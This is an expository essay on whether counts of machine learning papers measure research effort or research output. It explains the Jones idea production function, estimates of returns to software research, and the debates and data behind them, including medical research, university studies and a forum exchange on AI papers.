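# Whether machine learning paper counts measure research effort, research output or neither

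## How research effort and new ideas enter models of AI progress

A paper count is the number of machine learning papers from a given period listed in a database such as OpenAlex, a free catalogue of scholarly works, or arXiv, a repository where researchers post papers before or alongside formal publication. Paper counts are easy to obtain and cover many years. People who model AI progress are drawn to them because their models need values for research effort and the ideas it produces, and nobody can observe either directly.

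A paper count could measure either research effort or research output, since more papers may mean that more people are working or that the same people are finding more. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017), a study of research on computer chips, crops, medicine and other fields, used counts of medical publications to measure the effort going into cancer and heart disease. It noted that other studies had used publications to measure output.

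Whether an analyst treats paper counts as effort or as ideas can reverse the conclusion about whether research is getting harder. Suppose that over ten years the yearly number of papers in a branch of machine learning grows tenfold and the number of researchers fivefold, while the branch's algorithms improve by the same percentage every year. An analyst who treats papers as effort concludes that research has become much harder, since the same yearly gain now takes ten times the work. An analyst who treats them as ideas concludes that research has become easier, because each researcher now finds twice as many ideas as before.

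### The Jones law of motion

An idea production function is a formula for how fast new ideas arrive, given how much research is going on and how much people have already discovered. Past discoveries affect how hard it is to make new ones.

Ideas have no natural unit, so growth economists choose one. Bloom and colleagues follow the usual convention of defining an idea as whatever raises productivity by a fixed percentage. A steady flow of ideas then produces steady exponential growth. They concede that a more accurate title for their paper would ask whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. Their claim that ideas are getting harder to find is therefore about percentage gains, and it could be true even in a field that produces a growing number of clever proposals.

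In the simplest production function, the growth rate is proportional to the number of researchers, and a fixed number of researchers can sustain exponential growth for ever. The economist Charles Jones objected in 1995 that the American record contradicts this. Bloom and colleagues put the rise in US research effort since the 1930s at a factor of 23, over a period when productivity growth did not speed up to match. Jones proposed a more general formula, now known as the Jones law of motion:

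(1/A)(dA/dt) = θ A^(−β) I^λ

*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) surveys ways to fit this equation to data and applies it to several kinds of software. The equation's terms are as follows.

- A is the level of the technology. Jones used it for the productivity of a whole economy; models of AI usually use software efficiency, which is roughly how little computing power a given level of performance requires. The left side of the equation is the growth rate of A.
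- I is the research input at that time, such as the number of researchers at work.
- θ (theta) is a scaling constant. It sets the overall pace and absorbs the choice of units, so that counting researchers in thousands changes θ and nothing else.
- λ (lambda) governs the effect of doing more research at once. With λ = 1, doubling I doubles the growth rate. With λ = 0.5, doubling I raises it by about 41%.
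- β (beta) governs the effect of past progress on further progress. With β = 0 there is no effect. With β above 0, the growth rate falls as A rises, unless I rises to compensate. A negative β would mean that discoveries make later ones easier.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, multiplies both sides of the equation by A and writes it as dA/dt = δ R^λ A^(1−β), where R is the research input and δ is the constant. The parameters λ and β mean the same in both versions.

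The constant θ matters for paper counts because it absorbs any fixed ratio between papers and effort. If every paper represented the same amount of effort in every year, an analyst could replace I with the number of papers, and only θ would change. The same would be true if a database missed half of all papers, provided it missed half every year. Paper counts become misleading when the number of papers produced per unit of effort drifts over time.

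### Three meanings of "diminishing returns"

Writers on AI progress use "diminishing returns" to mean three different conditions on this equation, and a field can meet one without meeting the others.

A λ below 1 means that researchers crowd one another at a given moment, with existing knowledge held fixed. Two teams may chase the same result, or a problem may not split into enough parts to occupy everyone. Economists call this "stepping on toes". Bloom and colleagues set λ to 1 in their main analysis, partly because of how they measured effort. They divided research spending by the wages of skilled workers, so if later recruits are less talented and earn less, each adds less to the total. They also expected crowding to be worse when research doubles within a year than when it doubles gradually. They saw no consensus in the literature on the right value, and cited work that considers a λ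 above 1, since researchers can also help one another. A plain paper count has no wage adjustment, so a λ estimated from it would reflect any decline in the average researcher's contribution as well as crowding.

Another is β above 0, which means that each further percentage gain takes more work than the last. Tadepalli gives two examples of easy gains that can be found only once and that AI research has already used up: removing duplicated text from training data, and correcting the balance between a model's size and the amount of data it learns from. With β = 0.5 and a fixed amount of research, the growth rate halves by the time A has quadrupled. When β is between 0 and 1, the absolute gain per year keeps rising even with fixed effort, but the percentage gain shrinks.

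For long-run forecasts, what matters most is whether r = λ/β is below 1. This ratio, called the returns to research, is the number of times A eventually doubles when I doubles once. Doubling the research input eventually quadruples A if r = 2, but multiplies it by only about 1.41 if r = 0.5. Crowding and harder ideas both lower r, but they don't necessarily bring it below 1. A field with λ = 0.8 and β = 0.4 has both problems, and its r is still 2. Evidence that AI labs duplicate one another's work, or that the easy gains have gone, is therefore not enough to show whether doubling effort would more or less than double efficiency.

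Research productivity, the growth rate of A divided by the research input I, is easy to confuse with all of these. Under the Jones law it equals θ A^(−β) I^(λ−1), so both crowding and harder ideas make it fall. It also falls faster when the field advances faster. Bloom and colleagues found that keeping up Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, took 18 times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971, so research productivity fell by a factor of 18. Yet β was much lower for chips than for the US economy as a whole. Productivity fell steeply because firms put so much research into chips and advanced the technology so far. A falling ratio of AI progress to papers could have the same explanation, even if papers measured effort perfectly.

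The value r = 1 becomes a threshold if AI systems take over AI research. More efficient software would let the same chips run more automated researchers, so research input would rise in proportion to A. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) shows that putting I = cA into the Jones law makes the growth rate proportional to A^(λ−β). Progress therefore speeds up if r is above 1, continues at a constant rate if r is 1, and slows if r is below 1. This assumes that computing power for experiments does not limit progress.

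*Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, Epoch AI's summary of the survey by Erdil and colleagues, who worked there, warns that the simple model overstates the case for acceleration if better software does little to reduce the computing power that experiments need. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments*, derive the condition for acceleration when the computing power for experiments stays fixed. If extra labour can partly make up for this limit, the condition is (1 − ε)r > 1, where ε is the percentage rise in effective research input from 1% more computing power for experiments. If labour cannot make up for it, no value of r is high enough. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, obtained opposite answers on whether labour can make up for limited computing power from two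 models, only one of which allowed for experiments that must grow along with the largest AI systems.

### Estimating r from two growth rates

Data on AI research are usually too sparse to estimate λ and β separately, but the simplest estimate of r requires neither. It assumes A and I grow at steady exponential rates, gA and gI.

1. The Jones law becomes gA = θ A^(−β) I^λ.
2. Since gA is constant, the right side must be constant too, so the growth of its two factors cancels out: −β gA + λ gI = 0.
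3. Rearranging gives r = λ/β = gA/gI.

If software efficiency (A) doubles every year and research input (I) doubles every two years, for example, then r = 2. Because the formula uses only growth rates, an analyst can use a proxy for effort that is wrong in level but grows at the right rate. A fast-growing paper count lowers the estimate of r when it is used for I, in the denominator, and raises the estimate when it is used for A, in the numerator.

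The derivation assumes steady growth, which real fields do not always have. If companies suddenly doubled their research staff, research input I would jump at once while A took years to catch up, and a ratio taken over the first few years would be too low. Erdil and colleagues call using this ratio the naive method. They accept it for rough calculations, but found that it can differ from more careful statistical estimates by a factor of three or more. All the methods they surveyed will give a wrong answer if the analyst uses the wrong measure of input or output.

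### What the basic measures count

Software efficiency, the usual choice for A, measures how much less computing power an AI system needs than before to reach the same performance. Ho and Whitfill illustrate it by setting software efficiency at 1 in a base year, 2024. If the algorithms of 2025 match the performance of 2024 models with a third of the computing power, software efficiency in 2025 is 3. They admit that this approach treats all software from a given year as equally good, which is doubtful.

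The computing power may be that needed to train a model or to run one. The step I = cA applies directly to running a model, since a model that needs less computing power can run in more copies. A gain in training efficiency instead yields a more capable model, so the step also assumes that capability converts into a proportional number of extra researchers. Chan and colleagues point out that existing estimates of r for AI use training efficiency.

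The ideal measure of I would be researchers' time, adjusted for quality, plus the computing power they use for experiments. No public database holds that, so analysts use the number of papers or the number of unique authors, meaning different people who published at least one relevant paper in the period. Both measures require deciding which papers are relevant. For computer vision, Erdil and colleagues took the works that OpenAlex files under both "computer vision" and "deep learning". Their input was unique authors, according to Epoch AI's summary.

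Counts of papers and counts of unique authors are easy to mix up. Ho and Whitfill describe their input as the number of papers, reasoning that more productive researchers publish more and should count for more. Chan and colleagues, citing the same work, describe the input as the number of unique authors. The difference wouldn't matter if the number of papers per author never changed, because both counts would then grow at the same rate.

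Papers per person can be calculated in two ways. Full counting credits every co-author with the whole paper, so it gives the average number of papers that carry a person's name. Fractional counting splits the credit for each paper among its co-authors, so the average is total papers divided by unique authors. If a field produces two papers in a year, each with three authors, and one person worked on both, there are five unique authors and six author credits. Full counting gives 6/5 = 1.2 papers per person, and fractional counting gives 2/5 = 0.4. If the same five people did the same work but all signed both papers, the full count would rise to 2, while the fractional count would stay at 0.4.

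## The view that paper counts measure research effort

Every machine learning paper takes work, because someone has to write the code, run the experiments and respond to reviewers. Growth in the number of papers is therefore a sign that people are doing more research.

A paper count can measure research effort even if it mixes year-long projects with short notes, as long as the average work per paper stays the same. A change in that average may not matter much if the count has grown many times over. Clancy makes a similar argument about corn in *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*. Research on corn yields grew between 6-fold and 20-fold over about 40 years, while yields kept growing at much the same pace. Some of that research had other goals, such as drought resistance. But for research productivity to have stayed constant, the share aimed at yields would have had to fall by 83% to 95%, which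 Clancy doesn't believe. Similarly, if a field publishes ten times as many papers and progresses no faster, its research productivity has fallen unless the average work per paper fell by 90%.

This supports a conclusion about direction, such as that research has become less productive. It gives weaker support to an estimate of r, because a much smaller error can move the estimate from one side of 1 to the other.

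Paper counts also exist where other data do not. Erdil and colleagues point out that Bloom and colleagues wanted to study the falling price of light, but gave up because they couldn't put together a matching series for research. Even their measure for computer chips, one of their best cases, required some improvising. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2019) explain in *Online Appendix to “Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?”* that they started with the research spending of more than 35 companies. Firms such as IBM and Toshiba also did research on other things, so the economists multiplied each firm's spending by the share of its patents that concerned semiconductors. Their spending measure therefore already relied partly on counting documents. For crop protection, they had no breakdown of private spending by crop, so they used the average of three related measures.

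Research effort is even harder to measure in narrow fields of machine learning, because a company's accounts don't show what it spends on, say, reinforcement learning (training a system by trial and error). Papers have dates, named authors and subject labels, so an analyst can use them to build a yearly series for such a field.

Another argument for counting papers is that the count can reflect differences in the quality of researchers. In a headcount, a student who helped with one experiment counts the same as a full-time researcher who led five projects, whereas a paper count gives more weight to people who publish more. Bloom and colleagues' wage adjustment has a comparable effect, since a researcher who earns twice the standard wage counts as two.

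### Medical research as a precedent

The best-known use of publications to measure research input is in medicine. Bloom and colleagues wanted to know whether a given amount of research effort on cancer and heart disease saves fewer years of life than it used to. They found it difficult to break down research spending by disease, so they used PubMed, a database of medical publications whose records carry standard subject headings. They counted all publications filed under "Neoplasms" (tumours), "Breast Neoplasms" and "Heart Diseases", and separately counted those that the headings identified as clinical trials. For their separate study of new medicines, they considered a detailed database of drug trials, but they say its data are reliable only after the mid-1990s, too late for a long series.

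Their output measure doesn't depend on publications at all. It is the number of years of life that a fall in deaths from the disease saves, which they calculate by multiplying three numbers:

- the share of all deaths that the disease causes;
- the average number of years that a person who dies of it loses;
- the percentage fall in the disease's death rate.

If a disease causes a quarter of deaths, each victim loses 12 years, and the death rate falls by 2%, the gain is 0.25 × 12 × 0.02 = 0.06 years per person, or 60 years per 1,000 people. Bloom and colleagues give about the same figure for all cancers in the 2000s, down from a peak of more than 100 around 1990. They use years gained rather than percentage growth because life expectancy has tended to rise by a fixed number of years per decade. The result is a trend in research productivity, in years of life per publication, not an estimate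 of r.

The table gives the results from their 2017 working paper. The cancer figures cover 1975 to 2006, and the heart disease figures cover 1968 to 2011.

| Disease | Rise in all publications | Fall in productivity | Rise in clinical trials | Fall in productivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All cancers | 3.5-fold | by a factor of 1.2 | 14.1-fold | by a factor of 4.8 |
| Breast cancer | 5.9-fold | by a factor of 8.2 | 16.3-fold | by a factor of 22.6 |
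| Heart disease | 5.1-fold | by a factor of 5.3 | 24.2-fold | by a factor of 25.3 |

Productivity fell in all six cases, but the size of the fall depends heavily on whether one counts publications in general or clinical trials as the input. The output, years of life saved, is the same under either count, so the whole difference comes from the input. For all cancers, clinical trials grew four times as much as publications in general, and the measured fall in productivity is four times as large.

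The result for all cancer publications is also fragile. If the average cancer publication represented a sixth less work in 2006 than in 1975, a decline of about 0.6% a year, productivity did not fall at all. The conclusion for breast cancer is much safer, because the work behind each publication would have had to shrink by 88% to cancel out the fall in productivity.

The size of the measured fall also depends on the starting year. For all cancers, measured productivity rose until the mid-1980s and fell afterwards. In 1985 each publication of a clinical trial corresponded to more than 8 years of life saved per 100,000 people, and by 2006 to just over one. An analyst who began in 1985 would therefore report a steeper fall than one who began in 1975.

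Counts of clinical trials look like a better measure of effort than counts of all publications, because a trial is a distinct and regulated experiment, while "all publications" can include comments and summaries. But Durvasula, Eyuboglu and Ritzwoller (2024) found in *Counting Clinical Trials* that the searches used to identify trials also pick up works that only discuss them, such as literature reviews and analyses that pool earlier results. Changes in scientific publishing have made this error larger over time.

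To correct for it, the economists had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 judge from the abstracts of many publications whether each reported a trial of a medicine in people. They then trained smaller language models on these judgements to sort the rest. The rates of false positives and false negatives both stayed below 5%. The models identified about 150,000 trial publications from 2010 to 2022, and the number per year barely changed. Misclassification had produced the sharp rise in trials since 2010 that the earlier method showed.

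This doesn't refute the table's figures, because the new data begin in 2010, whereas the cancer figures end in 2006 and those for heart disease in 2011. It is unknown whether the same error inflated the count of trials in the 1980s and 1990s. But using the same search for every year can still produce false growth, because the mix of works it finds changes. Durvasula and colleagues similarly doubt that simple counts of all biomedical publications are a stable measure of research effort, because they found a large increase in articles that summarise existing literature and a shift in where the research comes from.

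### Counting the authors of machine learning papers

Tamay Besiroglu applied the approach to machine learning in a 2020 master's thesis, but counted people instead of publications. Clancy says the input was the number of unique authors who published on a topic, according to arXiv and Web of Science, an index of scholarly journals. Besiroglu measured output by progress on 93 benchmarks, which are standard tests such as sorting a fixed set of images into categories. Of these, 56 were in computer vision, and the rest were in natural language processing and machine learning on graphs (data about things and the links between them).

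In computer vision the number of authors grew about tenfold, but progress on the benchmarks did not speed up. The other two areas showed the same pattern. Besiroglu estimated that research productivity fell by between 4% and 26% a year. At 4% a year it halves in 17 years, and at 26% in a little over two. Bloom and colleagues put the average fall for computer chips at 6.8% a year. Besiroglu also found that crowding among researchers outweighed the benefit of building on earlier results.

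Counting unique authors has an advantage over counting papers, because a researcher who splits one study into three papers adds three to the paper count but only one to the author count. The number of unique authors is also closer to what Jones had in mind, the number of researchers at work.

Author counts are still an imperfect measure of effort. Someone who spends a month on a project counts as much as someone who spends a year, so the total overstates the growth in effort if occasional contributors become more common. The total also rises if teams start naming helpers as authors instead of thanking them in a footnote. It leaves out people whose employers don't let them publish.

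Some of the measured decline may also come from the output side. Accuracy on a fixed test can't exceed 100%, so gains in percentage points have to shrink as systems approach that limit, however productive the researchers are. The result therefore depends partly on how an analyst converts scores into a rate of progress. But the number of authors rose tenfold, so small adjustments wouldn't change the finding that each one adds less to the yearly rate of progress.

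### Estimates of r from author counts

Besiroglu also worked with Erdil and a third researcher on the 2024 survey of estimation methods, which again used unique authors. They took the author data from OpenAlex and studied four fields: computer vision, reinforcement learning, SAT solvers and linear programming. A SAT solver is a program that checks whether any combination of true and false values satisfies a logical formula. Linear programming finds the best solution to a problem whose goal and limits are all linear, such as the cheapest way to meet a set of orders.

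They had only one number for output in each field, the average growth rate of software efficiency over a period of four to 21 years. One number can't determine the three parameters of the Jones law, so they used Bayesian inference, which starts with a range of possible values and narrows it using the data.

1. They add random variation to the Jones law, so that the same research input can lead to somewhat faster or slower progress.
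2. They choose a wide starting distribution for λ and β. Together these imply a median of 1 for r, with a 90% interval from 0.027 to 37.5.
3. For each combination of parameters, they calculate how likely the observed improvement in efficiency would be, given the yearly number of authors.
4. They give more weight to the combinations that make the observed improvement more likely, and read off the new distribution of r.

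The next table shows the results, along with the simple growth-ratio estimate for each field and the time the number of authors took to double. Since r is the growth rate of output divided by the growth rate of input (the number of authors), the doubling time of input is r times the doubling time of output.

| Field | Efficiency doubles every | Authors double every | Growth-ratio estimate of r | Median r | 90% interval |
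|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 9 months | 13 months | 1.45 | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | 11 months | 18 months | 1.66 | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| SAT solvers | 2 years | 8.3 years | 4.17 | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |
| Linear programming | 6.3 years | 9.5 years | 1.51 | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |

All four medians are above 1, but SAT solvers are the only case where the whole interval is above 1. SAT solvers also have by far the highest r, even though their efficiency improved much more slowly than that of computer vision. Their r is high because the number of authors hardly grew.

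These estimates are compatible with Besiroglu's finding that research productivity is falling. If efficiency in computer vision grows at a steady rate while the number of authors doubles every 13 months, then research productivity halves every 13 months. r is still about 1.4 because efficiency doubles faster than the number of authors.

The two sets of results are harder to compare on crowding. Besiroglu found strong crowding, while the median estimates of λ in the 2024 survey are above 1 in all four fields, which suggests the opposite. But the intervals are so wide that these medians hardly count as evidence. For computer vision, λ could be anywhere from 0.29 to 6.02 and β from 0.22 to 4.05. Many pairs of values with roughly the right ratio fit the single observation about equally well.

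The starting assumptions also help explain why the intervals for r are narrow. Erdil and colleagues chose them so that, before any data were included, the model's typical outcome was steady exponential growth in both authors and efficiency. The growth-ratio estimate also assumes steady exponential growth, so it is not surprising that the median for computer vision is almost the same. Erdil and colleagues say their choice had a considerable effect. When efficiency grows much more slowly than the model assumes, the method tends to attribute part of the shortfall to diminishing returns, which lowers r.

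The output figures are rough too. The survey derived the two-year doubling time for SAT solvers by combining the usual doubling time for hardware under Moore's law with a paper's conclusion that better algorithms had contributed at least as much as better hardware. For reinforcement learning, "efficiency" means how much practice a system needs, not how much computing power it uses.

The intervals are based on the assumption that the number of unique authors measures research effort. Erdil and colleagues say that their results are sensitive to this choice and that they had too little data to compare it with other input measures. They think any serious input measure should at least explain progress better than a model in which research has no effect (λ = 0). They could run that test for computer chess and US productivity, but not for these four fields. They write that even if the input measure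 is poor, the exercise is still useful as a demonstration of the method.

The computer vision count can overstate growth in research effort because it leaves out work that did not involve deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers. At a doubling every 13 months, the number of authors would have grown about 600-fold between 2012 and 2022. Deep learning was a small part of computer vision in 2012 and later became the standard approach. A researcher who had worked on image recognition for years and switched to neural networks in 2015 would be counted as a new author, although the switch added nothing to the total effort going into computer vision.

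Whether this is an error depends on what the efficiency figure covers. If it describes progress in deep learning alone, people who switch are new effort. If earlier work on computer vision also contributed, a broader count would be more suitable. Erdil and colleagues note that in a new field a narrow measure can grow much faster than a broad one, because it starts from a lower base. A broader count would therefore probably give slower growth in the input and a higher r.

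### From authors to papers

Ho and Whitfill, writing for Epoch AI in 2025, extended the same Bayesian method to language models. They defined the relevant research as works that OpenAlex files under both "natural language processing" and "deep learning". The median r for language models was higher than for computer vision or reinforcement learning, and its whole 90% interval was above 1.

Ho and Whitfill say that their paper count follows the approach of earlier work, but the 2024 survey, whose method they cite, counted unique authors. For computer vision they list the same two OpenAlex subject codes as the survey, so both start from the same collection of works. If "papers" is meant literally, the measure changed from unique authors to works, and nobody announced the change. But "papers" may be a loose description of an author count, which is how Chan and colleagues seem to have understood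 it.

How much this matters depends on how fast the field is growing. The number of papers equals the number of unique authors multiplied by papers per author (fractional count), so the growth rate of papers is the growth rate of authors plus that of papers per author. For illustration, suppose that papers per author rise or fall by 3% a year, and take the growth-ratio estimates from the table above.

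- In computer vision, authors grow by about 64% a year (as a continuous rate). Switching to papers changes this to 67% or 61%, and r moves from 1.45 to about 1.4 or 1.5.
- In linear programming, authors grow by only about 7% a year. Switching to papers changes this to roughly 10% or 4%, and r moves from 1.51 to about 1.1 or 2.6.

Confusing the two counts can change the conclusion in a slow-growing field, but it does little harm in a field expanding as fast as computer vision was, unless the number of papers per researcher changes quickly. If language model research has grown that fast, the estimate for language models should be fairly safe from this problem. Ho and Whitfill had other doubts about the paper count and also tried an input based on staff and computing power at OpenAI.

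Giving more weight to people who publish more is sensible within a single year, but harder to defend over time. Suppose better software lets everyone in a field write twice as many papers in the same number of hours. An analyst who uses the paper count to measure research input would conclude that research effort has doubled. That would be right if the extra papers came from extra experiments and contained as many new ideas as the old ones, since the field would then be doing twice as much research, but wrong if people had only become faster at writing. The analyst would have to examine the contents of the papers to tell which had happened, because the number of hours or researchers behind them would not help.

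## The view that paper counts measure research output

If papers stand for ideas, researchers who start writing twice as many in the same number of hours have become twice as productive. Universities and funders usually see publications this way. They pay researchers to discover things and tell others about them, and most academic discoveries reach other people through papers.

The US National Science Board's *Discovery* (2025), part of a series of official reports on American science, treats research spending and the number of scientists as inputs and lists publications among the outputs, along with patents, products and new firms that come later. Abramo and D'Angelo, who study research assessment in Italy, write in an essay for the OECD that 16 of the EU's 28 pre-Brexit members tie some research funding to performance, which assessors judge partly from publications and citations.

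Peer review is another reason to count papers as output. Reviewers should reject work that only repeats known results, so each accepted paper should contain something new. A researcher who finds nothing still counts in a headcount but, in principle, adds nothing to the paper count. The Board's figures come from the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES). According to the NCSES *Technical Appendix*, staff start from Scopus, a commercial index that takes account of journals' peer-review policies, and filter it further to keep only original, high-quality research. This argument is weaker for arXiv, where papers can appear before peer review.

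### Papers in knowledge production functions

Economists who study universities often use publications as the output in a knowledge production function, the same kind of formula as the Jones law.

In *Measuring Science*, Adams and Griliches (1996) used papers and citations because those were the data available for American universities. They cautiously put "output" in quotation marks. In official figures, spending rose much faster than papers, which implied sharply diminishing returns. When they switched to newer data from an expanding set of journals, the diminishing returns disappeared for the system as a whole. They then had to ask why the price of academic research was rising so much faster than other prices.

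They also estimated how the number of papers responds to research spending at a single university in a single field. The coefficient was about 0.5, so doubling the spending would yield about 41% more papers. When they used the number of scientists and engineers as the input instead, the coefficient rose to 0.8, so doubling that number would yield about 74% more papers. They took the gap as a sign that spending alone is a poor measure of research input.

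Adams and Griliches (1996) studied eight fields in the 1980s in a companion paper, *Research Productivity in a System of Universities*. In most fields, papers and citations grew at about the same rate as spending, but at individual leading universities, returns diminished in nearly every case. They suggest that universities benefit from one another's discoveries, which an analysis of each university separately would miss. Errors in assigning spending to universities and fields could also explain the difference. Similarly, an analyst who studied the papers of one AI lab might find diminishing returns that don't exist in the field as a whole.

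Rosenbloom, Ginther and colleagues (2015), in *The Effects of Research & Development Funding on Scientific Productivity*, studied chemistry at 147 American universities from 1990 to 2009. They used publications because, they argued, public research funding is meant to contribute to economic growth, and the first step is to find out whether it produces knowledge. Their model relates a university's publications each year to its faculty numbers and its federal and other research funding the year before, allowing for lasting differences between universities and for changes that affect all of them. An extra $1 million in funding was associated with six or seven more papers the following year.

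Between 1990 and 2009 the number of papers rose by about 170%, while spending rose by nearly 70% and faculty numbers hardly changed. If paper counts measure output, each dollar produced almost 60% more knowledge in 2009 than in 1990. But the counts come from Web of Science, which more than doubled the number of chemistry journals it covered. In the journals it already covered in 1990, the number of papers rose by about 80%, only slightly more than spending. Some of the added journals presumably carried new research that the older ones had no room for, so the true increase in output probably lies between 80% and 170%.

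The number of papers can also rise while their quality falls. Rosenbloom and colleagues describe a study by Popp of government spending on energy research in 14 countries. Popp found no diminishing returns to extra funding in the number of papers, but concluded that the papers might be of lower quality.

Abramo and D'Angelo accept publications as the output of research but reject papers per researcher as a measure of productivity. They argue that it would work only if all research used the same resources and all papers had the same impact. They instead divide the value of a researcher's publications, estimated mainly from citations, by the researcher's wage and the cost of other resources. By this measure, the productivity of Italian science professors rose by an average of 46.6% between 2009–12 and 2013–16. They attribute the increase to new incentives, including a national research assessment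 and promotion rules with publication and citation thresholds. Those incentives could have led professors to make more discoveries, but also to choose topics that attract citations or to divide their work into more papers.

American officials have been more reluctant to treat such figures as a measure of productivity. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the country's basic research, began its *SRS Publication Trends Study* because the number of American articles had levelled off in the early 1990s while funding and the number of researchers kept growing. Scientific American's *Diminishing returns?* describes an NSF-commissioned report in which resources that yielded 129 papers in 1990 yielded only 100 in 2001. The magazine presented this 22% fall as a drop in productivity, but one possible explanation was that articles had become more comprehensive, in which case each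 one may have contained more knowledge.

In a later analysis, NSF found that academic papers per researcher stayed largely flat from 1994 to 2011, while spending per paper rose for much of the period. It warned that neither trend necessarily meant a change in productivity. When NSF credited every article in full, papers per researcher rose in the early 2000s and then fell back to the 1994 level, but the figure declined slightly over the whole period when it split the credit for joint articles. NSF attributed that decline to growing collaboration.

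Paper counts are especially hard to interpret where companies do much of the research. US spending on research and development rose by 56% after inflation between 2014 and 2023, according to the National Science Board. The number of American articles rose by less than 1% over the same years, according to NCSES's *Discovery* (2026). If articles were the measure of output, American research productivity would have fallen by 35%. But businesses accounted for about 90% of the increase in spending, and much of their work is product development that need not lead to papers. NCSES warns that paper counts are easy to misread because countries divide research differently between companies, governments and universities, and that fraudulent and AI-generated articles may complicate the counts further.

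### Harrison's study of AI papers and Scher's reply

In December 2024, two people on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion website, disagreed about how to apply this reasoning to AI. In *Are New Ideas in AI Getting Harder to Find?*, Harrison (2024) looked for a growing "burden of knowledge". The idea is that the more a field has discovered, the more its researchers must learn before they can add anything. They can cope by specialising and working in larger teams, so their papers should have more authors and longer reference lists.

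Harrison searched Semantic Scholar, a free academic search engine, for AI papers and got about 328,000 results. Standards differ between journals, so Harrison kept only papers from 12 long-running journals and conferences, most of which had more than 50 papers in the results from before 2000. This left 5,186 papers from 1983 to 2023. Harrison also examined 1,422 arXiv papers from 2012 onwards with more than 15 citations each.

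The average numbers of authors and references per paper rose in both groups, and faster on arXiv. Harrison concluded that the burden of knowledge in AI was increasing and that progress by human researchers might need more and more resources. Earlier studies of mathematics and economics had found similar trends. Those studies covered only first-time authors, whereas Harrison included everyone, so a growing share of senior authors could explain part of the rise. Harrison estimated about an 80% chance that the trends would hold if the analysis were limited to first-time authors. The journal sample leaves out NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, because the search found too few of its older papers.

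Aaron Scher replied that academic customs were a more likely explanation. Scher suggested that supervisors now expect graduate students to write more papers, which students can do partly by collaborating more. Scher proposed comparing the number of papers with the number of researchers instead. If both grew at the same rate, the hours of research behind each paper would be unchanged, and so would the difficulty of finding ideas. Scher expected that the number of papers was growing faster than the number of researchers, which would make ideas seem easier to find.

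Suppose that 1,000 researchers write 500 papers in one year, and that ten years later 4,000 researchers write 2,000. Each paper still takes two researcher-years, so on Scher's reasoning ideas are as hard to find as before. If the 4,000 researchers wrote 3,000 papers, each would take only 1.33 researcher-years, and ideas would seem to have become easier to find. *Is the United States Losing Its Preeminence in Higher Education?* makes the same inference about American universities, where faculty numbers grew more slowly than papers, and concludes that research productivity rose.

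Scher's comparison is better suited to the question than average team size. If teams double in size while everyone joins twice as many projects, the ratio of researchers to papers stays the same. But Scher's explanation for larger teams, that students under pressure to publish may collaborate more, also weakens the conclusion that ideas are getting easier to find. The same pressure may lead students to write up smaller results. The number of papers would then grow faster than the number of researchers even if discoveries were as hard to make as before.

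Harrison conceded two weeks later that the original wording had been too strong and that cultural explanations were possible. Harrison now considered the data weak evidence for something already likely for other reasons. For instance, inventors' teams have also grown, which academic customs can't explain. Harrison also wanted to see the growth rates of papers and researchers, because their ratio would bear on the returns to research. Scher did not have the figures, and said in January 2025 that the expectation had rested mainly on the slow growth in the number of people earning AI doctorates. That leaves out many of the people who write AI papers, including students still working on their degrees and engineers who never began a doctorate. If these groups grew faster than the number of new doctorates, papers per researcher may not have risen.

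### Which units output should have

The main objection to using paper counts to measure research output is that models of AI progress require output in units of efficiency or capability, and a paper has no fixed size in those units. One paper may describe a method that cuts the computing power needed for training by a third, while another reports a slightly better score on one dataset. These differences would matter less if the average paper's contribution stayed the same over time.

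Suppose the number of papers a field publishes each year grows steadily from 100 to 1,000 over ten years. If each paper improves efficiency by 0.1%, the yearly improvement rises from about 10% to about 170%. If each paper instead adds a fixed amount, equal to 0.1% of the starting efficiency, the same growth in papers raises the yearly improvement only from 10% to about 22%, because later papers add to a much higher total.

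The percentage version matches the convention that Bloom and colleagues follow, which they say is consistent with patent statistics for most of the twentieth century. This version is hard to apply to AI papers. If the number of computer vision papers grew about as fast as the number of authors did in Besiroglu's thesis, the average paper brought a much smaller percentage gain by the end of the period, because progress on the benchmarks did not speed up.

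A supporter of the output view could accept this and say that researchers still find ideas as easily as before, but that each idea now does less to speed up progress. A similar dispute exists about the American economy. In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) measured ideas by patents and followed US firms over 45 years. Patents per unit of research input rose. Firms whose patenting grew faster also tended to have faster growth in labour productivity, and this link stayed fairly steady. However, firms' average growth after allowing for patents declined.

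Fort and colleagues accept that research spending has risen and productivity growth has not, but they dispute the conclusion that ideas are getting harder to find. They disagree with Bloom and colleagues partly about what counts as an idea and partly about the data, since Bloom and colleagues cite earlier work that found a decline in patents per dollar of research.

For a forecast of AI progress, whether papers are called effort or output matters less than the whole path from research effort to better systems. A forecaster who treats papers as output still has to estimate how much the average paper improves efficiency, and how that is changing. Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson (2022), in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*, avoided this step by measuring output directly, as the performance of 151 deep learning models on two computer vision tasks. They used publication records to estimate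 an input, the skill of each model's developers.

The best reply to the objection is that efficiency and benchmark scores leave out much of what AI researchers find.

- **New tasks.** When researchers first get a system to do something, there is no older method to serve as a baseline for software efficiency.
- **Theory.** An explanation of why a training method works may improve no system for years, although later researchers rely on it.
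- **Safety methods.** A technique that makes a model easier to monitor can be valuable even if it uses more computing power or slightly lowers test scores. An efficiency measure would count it as no progress, or as a step backwards.
- **Negative results.** A paper on a method that failed can save other teams months of work, but no benchmark score rises when it appears.

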